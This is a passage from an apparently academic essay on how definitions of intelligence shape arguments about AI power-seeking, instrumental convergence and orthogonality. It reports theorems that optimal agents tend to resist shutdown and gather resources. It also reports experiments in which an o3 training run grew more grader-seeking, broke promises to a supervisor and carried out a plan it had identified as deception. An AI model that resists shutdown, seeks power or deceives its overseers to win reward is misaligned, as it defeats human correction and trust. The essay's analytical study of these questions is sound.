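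Chollet's 2019 formula puts one limit on an intelligence explosion, because no learner can get more relevant information out of its experience than the experience contains. But the formula doesn't account for how long the experience takes to gather. AlphaGo Zero played far more games in three days than a person could play in a lifetime, so it learned in little time without being especially efficient in Chollet's sense. A system could stop improving on his measure and still learn much faster than people if it gathered experience quickly enough.

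### Fast learning and dangerous skills

The engineer Eric Drexler distinguishes learning from competence, much as Chollet distinguishes a learner from the skill program it produces. In people the two usually go together, but a bright student may know no medicine, and an excellent surgeon may have stopped learning years ago. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it, and the surgeon example is a good reason for that doubt.

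Developers can completely separate an AI system's skill from its ability to learn by training a model, stopping the training and running thousands of copies that learn nothing more. If those copies were expert at breaking into computer networks, they would be dangerous immediately. Yet if they could no longer adapt, they would have no intelligence under Chollet's definition, so a threat model that covered only efficient learners would miss them.

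The definition is more useful for dangers that don't exist yet. Suppose Quick and Slow are learning to break into networks instead of playing cards, and the numbers stay the same. After 10 hours of practice, a safety test finds that neither can do it. By the next test, at 50 hours, Quick has had the skill for 30 hours, while Slow is about halfway there. Learning efficiency therefore helps predict how long a reassuring test result will stay true. An efficient learner may also give less warning, because it makes fewer failed attempts that somebody could notice. The relevant figure is its efficiency at this kind of task. An average over many tasks, or a score on small, predictable games, could be a poor guide to it.

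The formula doesn't measure whether a system would use the skill. It assumes that a learner tries to produce the best program it can for each task, and Chollet states that he doesn't attempt to model why it would. If Quick broke into networks only when its owner asked it to look for weaknesses, and Slow attacked a hospital as soon as it knew how, their scores would still be 0.5 and 0.125.

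## How each definition changes the case for instrumental convergence

A score for how quickly a system learns to break into networks doesn't show whether it would ever do so. The instrumental convergence thesis is the best-known attempt to predict such behavior, even for a system whose goals nobody knows. Bostrom argues that some means would help agents with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, protecting one's goals from change, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. In his example, an agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove anything that might threaten it. Those threats might include people, whose bodies are also a resource.

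Intelligence matters to the argument because Bostrom thinks a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize the means that would serve its goals. This is close to a truism under his own definition, since skill at means-end reasoning largely consists of recognizing such means. If intelligence is defined as accurate prediction or fast learning, the claim needs its own support.

### Three claims in one thesis

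Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that often go under the same name:

- Goal Realization: certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

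Each claim is stronger than the one before it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if certain of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Most people who pursue money don't want to rule the world.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, separates what would be valuable to have from what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and would probably fail. An AI system whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to hoard resources or develop new technology first, because doing so would delay the milk. Gallow points out that when people say an AI system "will be incentivized" to gain power, as they often do, they can mean either that power would be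 valuable to the system or that it would be rational for the system to pursue it. Only the second meaning helps predict what the system will do.

Goal Realization is about goals and situations, so its truth doesn't depend on what "intelligence" means. Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit are about intelligent agents, so the evidence required to support them depends on which agents count as intelligent.

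### Convergence as a definition of intelligence

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor has suggested defining an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals. This makes one form of the thesis true automatically. She offers it as a rough definition that may have conceptual problems.

Taylor's main reason is that universal intelligence can give a low score to a capable agent that wants something other than reward. A machine trying to make paperclips isn't stupid because it makes few staples. Highly effective paperclip and staple makers would both gather energy, perhaps from the stars, and would differ mainly in what they made with it. Taylor's definition measures what they have in common. The words "tends to" allow for cases where an agent with a good strategy fails through bad luck.

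Under this definition, an agent that tended not to gain resources or protect itself could not count as highly intelligent. Goal Pursuit is therefore almost true by definition, though an agent might gain resources without pursuing them. At the top of the scale, the definition even favors Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because an agent that left most of the world's resources to people would score lower than an otherwise similar agent that took them. Whether anyone will build systems that are intelligent in this sense is an open question, and a system's record in forecasting or mathematics is little evidence either way. F and S, the systems that forecast the machine's setting and turn its dial, would both score about zero because neither gains resources or protects itself.

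One critic objected that convergent goals apply to games with many turns. Stored energy is useful to an agent that will move again, but not after the last move. But an agent can be intelligent in any game, including one that consists of answering a single question. The critic suspected that Taylor had defined intelligence by something that follows from it in certain games, which made the concept less general.

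Taylor answered that games with many turns matter more, since achievements such as inventing a technology take many steps. She was mainly interested in AI systems that are important or risky because they pursue convergent goals. She said a more general definition might exist for settings without such goals, but it was less clear to her what it would be. She also pointed out that if systems were scored by the accuracy of single answers, one that gave wrong answers on purpose would look unintelligent, which is the kind of mistake she wanted to avoid.

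Her answer is reasonable for a measure of risk, but it means that we can't count it as a finding that systems meeting her definition are risky.

Taylor's definition creates a problem for the usual argument about AI risk, which combines instrumental convergence with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Taylor notes that a very impatient agent would probably count as unintelligent, because it would neglect to build up energy for later. An agent that wanted to die as fast as possible would score lower still. Under this definition, then, an agent's intelligence depends partly on its goals. The definition builds in a form of convergence, but anyone who adopts it has to give up some of the orthogonality thesis.

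A weaker connection between intelligence and convergence is harder to dispute. If no way of thinking helped with more than one goal, a system would need a separate way of thinking for each goal, and general intelligence would be impossible. But this argument requires only shared means such as memory, logic and statistical inference, which F needs as much as a paperclip maker does. These means don't include control over anything outside the system.

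### Convergence and changing the world

Taylor also suggests that achieving a sufficiently specific outcome involves pursuing convergent goals. If so, her definition would largely agree with optimization power, which measures how improbable an outcome would have been by default. Her suggestion is plausible for an agent that wants to rearrange a solar system, but it isn't true in general, because S achieves its 3 bits of optimization every day with almost no resources. An improbable outcome requires resources or a long life only if it is hard to reach with what the system already has.

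Empowerment is the number of bits that a system's actions could carry into its later observations. A system with high empowerment already has a kind of power. If intelligence meant empowerment, "intelligent systems are powerful" would be true by definition, but whether such systems tend to seek more power would remain an open question.

### The theorem about optimal agents

The best-known mathematical results on convergence assume an agent that achieves its goals as well as possible. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) represent a highly intelligent agent as one that follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Their model world has a finite number of states, each of which gives a reward, and the agent's action affects which state comes next. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor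 γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

They understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V\*(s, R) − R(s) ]

- s is the agent's current state.
- R is a reward function, which gives every state a reward and so stands for a goal.
- V\*(s, R) is the most discounted reward that an agent starting in s could expect if R were its goal.
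- R(s) is the reward for the current state. The formula subtracts it because the agent can no longer affect where it is now.
- (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step.

If the reward for each of the machine's eight settings is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can turn the dial to any position will choose the setting with the highest reward. The highest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), so the agent's POWER is 8/9, or about 0.89. If the dial is stuck, the agent gets the reward for that one setting, and its POWER is 0.5. Like empowerment, POWER describes an agent's situation, so it is the same for F and S if both can reach the dial. An action is power-seeking in this sense if it leads to states with higher POWER than the alternative does.

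The argument that most goals favor such actions works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward must choose between two paths. One leads to permanent shutdown. The other leads to a choice between two rooms, A and B, and the agent can stay in either one forever. If the three states give rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, there are six possible arrangements. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them and one of the rooms does in the other four, so two thirds of the arrangements favor avoiding shutdown.

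The particular numbers don't matter, as long as they differ. In any arrangement where shutdown is best, swapping its reward with room A's makes carrying on best. Every arrangement that favors shutdown therefore has a partner that favors carrying on. The arrangements where room B is best are left over, so more arrangements favor carrying on than shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When one path leads to a set of long-run possibilities that contains a copy of what the other path offers, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favor the first path as favor the second.

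In the video game Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other long-run possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favor avoiding the ghosts, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real scoring. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximizing their average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that optimal agents that give weight to distant rewards tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

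The theorem has exceptions. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal account of the work, describes a small environment where one path leads to a dead end and the other to a further choice. Under one lopsided distribution of rewards, the dead end has about a 91% chance of being the better path. The results also cover only optimal agents that can see the whole state of a finite world, and trained systems are rarely optimal.

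In 2023 Turner added a note to the informal account, saying that its narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. The theorem assumes that an agent pursues reward. In practice, developers use reward as a signal to adjust a system, and the system can learn to behave in ways that earn reward without aiming at it. Turner's follow-up work drops the assumption of optimal behavior and treats reward more realistically.

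### Power in decision trees

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a more general approach that doesn't assume agents collect rewards at every step. Its agents face a branching series of choices and chance events, and each branch ends in a final outcome. An agent assigns a utility to every outcome and chooses the branch with the highest expected utility. To represent complete ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utilities at random from a distribution that favors no outcome over any other, allows any pattern of preferences, and assigns zero probability to indifference among all outcomes.

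An agent in a given position can bring about certain probability distributions over outcomes. It has more power if it can bring about a wider range of them. Tarsney compares four ways of defining "wider" precisely.

| The more powerful option | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Offers everything that the other offers, and more | Is more likely to take it than the other |
| Extends what the other offers in every direction | Is practically certain to take it |
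| Would offer everything that the other offers, and more, if some outcomes traded places | Is at least as likely to take it as the other |
| Would extend what the other offers in every direction if some outcomes traded places | Is more likely to take it than the other |

So power converges in several senses. But even together, these comparisons leave many pairs of options unranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking works for every way of drawing the utilities.

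The proof uses a choice between two kinds of power. With four possible outcomes, for example, a veto lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three at 1/3 each. A boost lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the veto, because the veto guarantees a good outcome and the boost gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Without knowing what agents tend to want, we can't say which kind of power they would choose.

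The instrumental convergence thesis predicts more when an agent could gain absolute power, which would let it bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximizes expected utility would rank any other position higher, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be most informative about AI systems that have a good chance of gaining such power. The thesis may have little predictive value in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

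A superintelligent system has a chance to change the world by definition if intelligence means the ability to do so, but if intelligence means prediction, someone still has to show that the system would have that chance.

### Objections from Gallow and Thorstad

Gallow warns that the definition of "power", like that of "intelligence", can make the thesis trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, it is certainly useful, but so is a birthday candle that one can have without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that results about power can be simple and still informative. For instance, if one position extends another in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach the more extensive position.

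Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random and finds that the agent tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, and give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, better reasoning or more resources. Tarsney is more favorable to survival as a convergent goal, arguing that an agent could usually get the same result as dying by staying alive and doing nothing. The difference seems to depend on what agents can care about. If an agent can care directly about whether it exists, dying and living idly are different outcomes, and an agent with random desires might prefer either.

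Thorstad makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. One is that the theorem supports the wrong premise. It concerns agents that resist shutdown, which matters mostly if those agents already want something that would disempower humanity, and it doesn't show that they would want this. An agent with more power in Turner's sense is better placed to achieve its goals, whether those are to control people or to save the whales.

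Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. Suppose shutdown is one of ten final states, each equally likely to have the highest reward, so that it is the best state for one goal in ten. If 91 sheep-counting states replace it, Dreamland contains the best state for 91 goals in 100, and by the same argument most agents will go there and stay. If that is right, designers can easily make agents harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see little difference between the dream states, then counting states was also a poor way to predict whether agents would avoid shutdown. This seems a strong objection to reading the theorem as a forecast, because the forecast depends on how finely someone divides the world into states.

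The remaining objection is that rearranged goals are weak evidence about the goals an agent actually has. Thorstad, for example, would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values produces a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become one. The same may be true of AI systems that learn from reasonably good data. Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. On both views, predicting what goals AI systems will have requires evidence about training.

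### Prediction in a passive environment

If intelligence is prediction, there is a simple case where the thesis fails completely. Suppose F is connected only to its gauge and a screen that nobody reads. It announces a forecast every day and earns a reward that depends on the machine's setting and on that day's announcement. Its expected total is

E[r₁] + γE[r₂] + γ²E[r₃] + …

where r₁ is today's reward, r₂ is tomorrow's, and so on. The environment is passive, so nothing F does changes the probabilities of later settings. We also have to assume that its actions don't affect what it will observe. Today's announcement then affects only the first term. F can do no better than to choose, each day, the announcement with the highest expected reward for that day.

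The result holds whatever the rewards are for, whether they follow log loss or go only to wrong guesses. All of F's actions lead to the same position, so F never has a reason to accept a lower reward now for a better position later, or to keep its options open. F would lose future rewards if its owner switched it off, but no announcement makes that more or less likely, so F has no reason to choose one that protects it.

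In Turner and colleagues' model, where rewards depend only on the state, every action F can take is optimal for every goal. If the machine's settings are random, F's POWER is 0.5 whatever it does. Goal Realization is false in this case because no action raises the chances of later success, so the two stronger claims lose their support. The argument doesn't depend on F's accuracy, so a perfect forecaster in the same position would have no more reason to seek power than one that guessed at random.

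But these assumptions are easy to break. If F bet its own money on its forecasts, its balance would be part of the environment, and today's bet would change what it could afford tomorrow. Keeping money in reserve would then serve many goals, even though F still had no effect on the machine. If F could choose which of two gauges to read, it might have a reason to give up some reward today to learn something useful for later. And if its forecasts influenced what they were about, for example by causing a floodgate to open, the environment would no longer be passive.

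Computing power is the most important exception. Turner and colleagues mention Marvin Minsky's example of an agent tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Minsky imagined that such an agent might rationally turn the whole planet, people included, into computing resources. No action can change whether the hypothesis is true, but the agent's chance of finding a proof depends on its hardware, which is part of its environment.

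Legg's and Bostrom's examples about the digits of pi show the same contrast. In Legg's passive example, the agent can only name the next digit and collect its reward. Only Bostrom's agent can do something now that helps it calculate more digits later, because it can turn the matter around it into computers.

A good predictor therefore needs at least two more things before it has a reason to seek hardware: actions that can obtain it, and a goal that extends beyond its current answer. Bostrom makes the second condition explicit in his argument about survival, which concerns an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. A system doesn't meet that condition if it answers each question with a fixed amount of computation and has no goal involving later questions. Predictive accuracy neither guarantees nor rules out either condition, so a low log loss shouldn't reassure us about a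 system with internet access and a long-term objective.

The compression account gives the same result, because a code's length depends on the quality of the forecasts behind it. Skill-acquisition efficiency is also neutral. An efficient learner in an active environment would discover sooner than others that resources help, but in F's position it would have no such fact to discover. Being good at learning doesn't imply wanting to become better at it. Bostrom points out that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own, and he mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

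### What developers build

A defender of the thesis could accept all this and reply that the definition makes little practical difference. Companies want systems that get things done and train them by rewarding success, so training and markets will select systems that achieve goals, however we define intelligence.

Redefining intelligence as prediction would not stop companies from building AI agents. Tarsney thinks it far from obvious that a highly capable system must be an agent, but expects people to choose to build increasingly agentic ones, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labor. Even a language model that isn't much of an agent on its own becomes part of one when a program prompts it for a plan, executes the plan and feeds back the results.

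But the reply turns a claim about all intelligent agents into a forecast about what companies will build and what training will produce, and evidence about either could refute that forecast. The reply also fits poorly with the theorems, which describe agents whose goals are random. Gallow suggests, before setting the point aside, that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any other particular thing. If so, random goals are a poor model for the systems that selection makes common.

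Selection also favors only means that improve performance during training. If tasks are short and the system gets fresh resources for each one, training doesn't reward saving resources or surviving until the next task. If tasks last for weeks and failure ends them early, training does reward staying in operation. The reply therefore supports Goal Pursuit for some means and some kinds of training. It doesn't support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit without a further argument about how far a system would go.

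### Evidence from trained models

Finding out what the grader rewards is one means that would help with nearly any training task. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come to rely on this information. This is difficult because a model serving its users and a model serving its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the users want.

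The experimenters therefore changed what models believed by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents each, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If both copies then tended to write in the style they associated with the grader, the model was following the grader. The documents described only what people and graders wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the models couldn't just imitate behavior they had read about.

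To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first applied it to models they had trained to please a grader, users or the developer's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then examined four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning, in which rewards for successful answers gradually change a model's behavior. It aimed at capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its choices between other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

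Another test replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then faced a task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| How often the model broke its promise | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| It had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It had learned that the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

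The difference made by beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A similar pattern appeared when the model had to choose whether to falsify a report to regulators. Training a model to cheat on tests had a comparable effect, raising the average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

These results weaken one of Thorstad's arguments. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that capable models understand what people mean and are less likely to pursue a badly stated goal at any cost. But in one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late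 o3 model identified its plan as deception in its reasoning and carried it out anyway, which suggests that a model can understand what people want and still not do it.

The experiment falls some way short of showing instrumental convergence in Bostrom's sense. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so their measure can't distinguish the two. The models also didn't gather resources or resist shutdown. The results do show that training can strengthen a strategy that is useful across many tasks, even when it conflicts with what the developers want. This is a propensity that no measure of how well the models code or predict would have detected.

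*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines how a tendency can spread without anyone rewarding it. In its simplest experiment, a small simulated system chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Rewards depended on an action's hidden quality, and the actions also had a trait that didn't affect the reward but was correlated with quality. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A tendency to hold on to resources could spread in the same way if it was correlated with success in training, or die out if it was correlated with failure.

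The variety of training may matter too. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training favors reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without such reasoning. A habit that works on one kind of task may be useless on another, while reasoning about what earns reward can help on all of them. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough variety it dominates by the end of training even if it starts out very rare. This hypothesis comes from a simplified model, not from measurements of real systems.

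If the hypothesis holds, the choice of definition could affect the systems themselves as well as the arguments about them. A developer who used Legg and Hutter's measure as a training target would reward success in as many environments as possible, and in the toy model such varied training favors reward-seeking. A forecaster trained on a fixed archive of past weather would have only one kind of task, and its answers could not improve any later state.

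## How arguments about impact and catastrophe move between intelligence and power

A tendency to gather resources leads to catastrophe only if a system can gain so much power that people can't stop it. Arguments about AI risk usually support this step with the claim that a system far more intelligent than people would find a way around them. This claim only restates the step if "intelligence" already means power, and otherwise it needs an explanation of how a system would turn intelligence into power.

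### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems may well become superintelligent, and people could not control them if they did.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Superintelligent AI therefore puts humanity's existence at risk.

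They think both premises are true if one reads them charitably, but only if "intelligence" changes its sense between them.

For premise 1, they draw on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain of interest. They call this general intelligence, meaning the same kind of intelligence humans have, but more of it. The premise seems to require this breadth, since a system that outperformed people at only a few things would be much easier to control.

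Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis by pointing out that a search for good plans can serve any goal. AIXI, the ideal agent from Legg and Hutter's work, is an example. Its rewards come from outside, and it cannot revise what counts as a reward, however good it becomes at earning rewards.

Müller and Cannon anticipate the objection that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so both premises apply to a generally intelligent system. The orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of the system's intelligence, and the rest might still affect which goals it kept.

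The argument would work if both premises were true under the same sense of "intelligence". Suppose that sense is general intelligence. People reflect on their goals, sometimes for ethical reasons, and sometimes change them. Someone who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand could come to doubt that this was worth doing. A defender of the orthogonality thesis would have to say that a superintelligent system could not reflect on its goals, would not do so, would never revise them, or would revise them but act as before. Müller and Cannon find none of these claims credible, given what people can do.

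Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any person, but it has no information about the world beyond the board. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that became dangerous because it calculated that it would win more often with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and perhaps no people. To reach that conclusion, it would have to switch from searching for good moves to searching for other things that affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon call this changing the frame. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is.

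They ask why a system that can widen its frame this much would stop before questioning the goal itself. They imagine an improved Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but can never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. The line between these thoughts seems arbitrary to them.

They accept that a highly capable instrumental system could cause great damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly, but they deny that it would be the uncontrollable superintelligence of the standard argument.

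### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He dismisses two of the four ways out. A superintelligent system could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do any thinking that people can. It would also act on whatever goals it ended up with, because in AI theory a goal is what a system acts to achieve. The remaining questions are whether it would reflect on its goals and whether it would revise them. Häggström thinks it would sometimes reflect, though how often might depend on its design, and that it would rarely revise.

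Suppose a system's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it evaluates whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its standard for "better" is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally lead to fewer of them, so the system can reflect perfectly well and still keep its original goal.

In exceptional cases, a paperclip maximizer would rewrite its own goal. A more powerful system might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximizer adopted ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promise 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The maximizer would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

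Häggström answers the point about the Go program by separating two meanings of "accessible". A system may be able to consider a claim without being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing all humans has no negative utility if it doesn't change the number of wins, and an intelligent Go program would conclude this. It can consider every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, but it rejects the ones that are false by its own standard.

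The reply is weakest where it relies on the system's own standard. The paperclip maximizer would abandon its goal if moral facts existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them compelled the agent to act on them. Häggström is skeptical that all three conditions hold, but he doesn't claim to have refuted the possibility. He also concedes that part of his case is circular. He argues that a system that gave up paperclips for something worthier could never really have had paperclips as its final goal, which assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

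Even a system that followed the true morality might not be safe. If that morality required maximizing pleasure, the system would have a reason to convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram.

### What survives of the objection

The replacement test settles much of this dispute. If we use Legg and Hutter's definition in both premises, AlphaZero is not a counterexample, because it scores very low, as Deep Blue does. A high-scoring agent would have to notice that being switched off matters in the environments where it does, so changing frames in this way is part of instrumental intelligence. It doesn't require any interest in whether the goal is worthwhile. A con artist, for example, understands very well why people keep promises and uses that understanding to make a living. Häggström seems right that both premises can use the same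 sense of "intelligence".

The objection still makes the argument harder to support. A system's superhuman results in games or exams are evidence for premise 1 only to the extent that they indicate an ability to achieve goals in many environments. Showing that people could not control the system also requires an account of the opportunities it would have on Earth, which an average over environments leaves out.

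The orthogonality thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Häggström's agents have one clear and fixed goal, and he attributes people's habit of trying out different goals to confusion about what they want. But nobody explicitly writes goals into a language model, and training on human writing might give it goals closer to people's confused ones. Such a system might well reconsider its goals, as Müller and Cannon expect, but the changes would not necessarily be improvements. In one small example, the o3 model recognized its own plan as deception and carried it out anyway, so it had the relevant concept but not the motive to act on it.

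The orthogonality thesis is easiest to accept if intelligence means prediction, because an excellent forecaster could have any goals or none. But under that definition, premise 1 needs separate evidence about control.

The general sense of intelligence can bias the argument toward reassurance. If a system counted as generally intelligent only when it would give up bad goals, superintelligent systems would be harmless by definition. A system that beat people at everything except giving up bad goals would fall outside the definition but be just as dangerous. Müller and Cannon don't define general intelligence this way. They include only the ability to reflect on goals, which doesn't by itself make a system safe.

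### Power in place of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power is what matters for AI's impact, and they would rather not use the word "intelligence" here. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment", which is almost exactly the definition of intelligence as environment modification.

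Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence from human history. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this power to knowledge, tools and technology, and they also credit large social organizations, such as governments, with helping civilization progress. Chapman, in *Better without AI*, similarly observes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that gave people much more power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution rather than an increase in innate intelligence.

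However, chimpanzees had as much time as humans but accumulated very little culture, so the difference in brains may have been necessary for it. The history suggests that intelligence gives a species little power until it has technology, but it doesn't show that a species could get the technology without the intelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared scenario into three steps: AI systems become more capable, capable systems gain power, and powerful systems escape control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing. In their account, people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to intervene earlier, by keeping capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Their methods include giving each system only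 the access its task requires, monitoring what it does, making its actions reversible and stopping it automatically if it crosses a safety threshold.

Separating capability from power improves the argument because the step between them becomes a claim that evidence could refute.

The follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, researchers have to test a drug on people to learn how it affects them, and societies restrict how fast they can do that.

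In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reply that replacing intelligence with power "obfuscates rather than clarifies". They cite a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. Size is also hard to define, since it is unclear whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a human. But a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a human, just as Mozart was clearly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

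This is a good answer to the complaint that intelligence is too vague to compare, but it doesn't address the point about power. The jet is larger than a person, but whether it will hit anyone depends on where it is flying.

The more important disagreement is whether a capable system could remove the outside limits. AI Futures Project expects that AI companies could use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained human teams with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander and colleagues see no reason for the limit on performance to be at the human level, since exceptional people and better methods have repeatedly raised it. Researchers can test these predictions without agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

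A definition of intelligence does affect another of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. But they also say that in chess, a person on such a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. The team then plays as well as the machine while the person contributes nothing. If AI's help counts as part of people's intelligence, people could match AI forever and still hand over every decision to it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control because more and more human work will consist of specifying and supervising what AI does, but this is a forecast about jobs and doesn't follow from comparing AI with people who use it.

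### Stalin and the physicists

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) describes how easily people confuse the two ideas. Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, once told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

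This objection fails against Legg and Hutter's formula for the same reason as the one about the billion dollars, since the army and the secret police were part of Stalin's environment. It does apply to the informal definition, which Patel had used. Stalin's career is still some evidence of intelligence, because he began as a cobbler's son and had to win his power against capable rivals.

Patel points out that if intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the people who have it, such as physicists, don't run the world. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump has power because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him, and together they helped it build an empire. Patel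 therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink the world.

### Inputs, copies and access

The obvious reply is that intelligence is one of several inputs to power. The most powerful people need not be the most intelligent, even if more intelligence would help anyone who wanted power. If power were the sum of four unrelated, normally distributed traits that mattered equally, perhaps intelligence, charisma, ambition and luck, then a person four standard deviations above average in power, roughly one in 32,000, would be about two standard deviations above average in intelligence, a level that one person in 44 reaches.

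In this example, a system with enough intelligence could make up for a lack of the other traits, because the traits are added together. If they were multiplied, a system with no authority would have no power, however intelligent it was. Much of the disagreement is about how far intelligence can substitute for authority, money and trust, or be used to obtain them. Rankings of powerful people can't resolve this, because they include nobody far outside the human range of intelligence.

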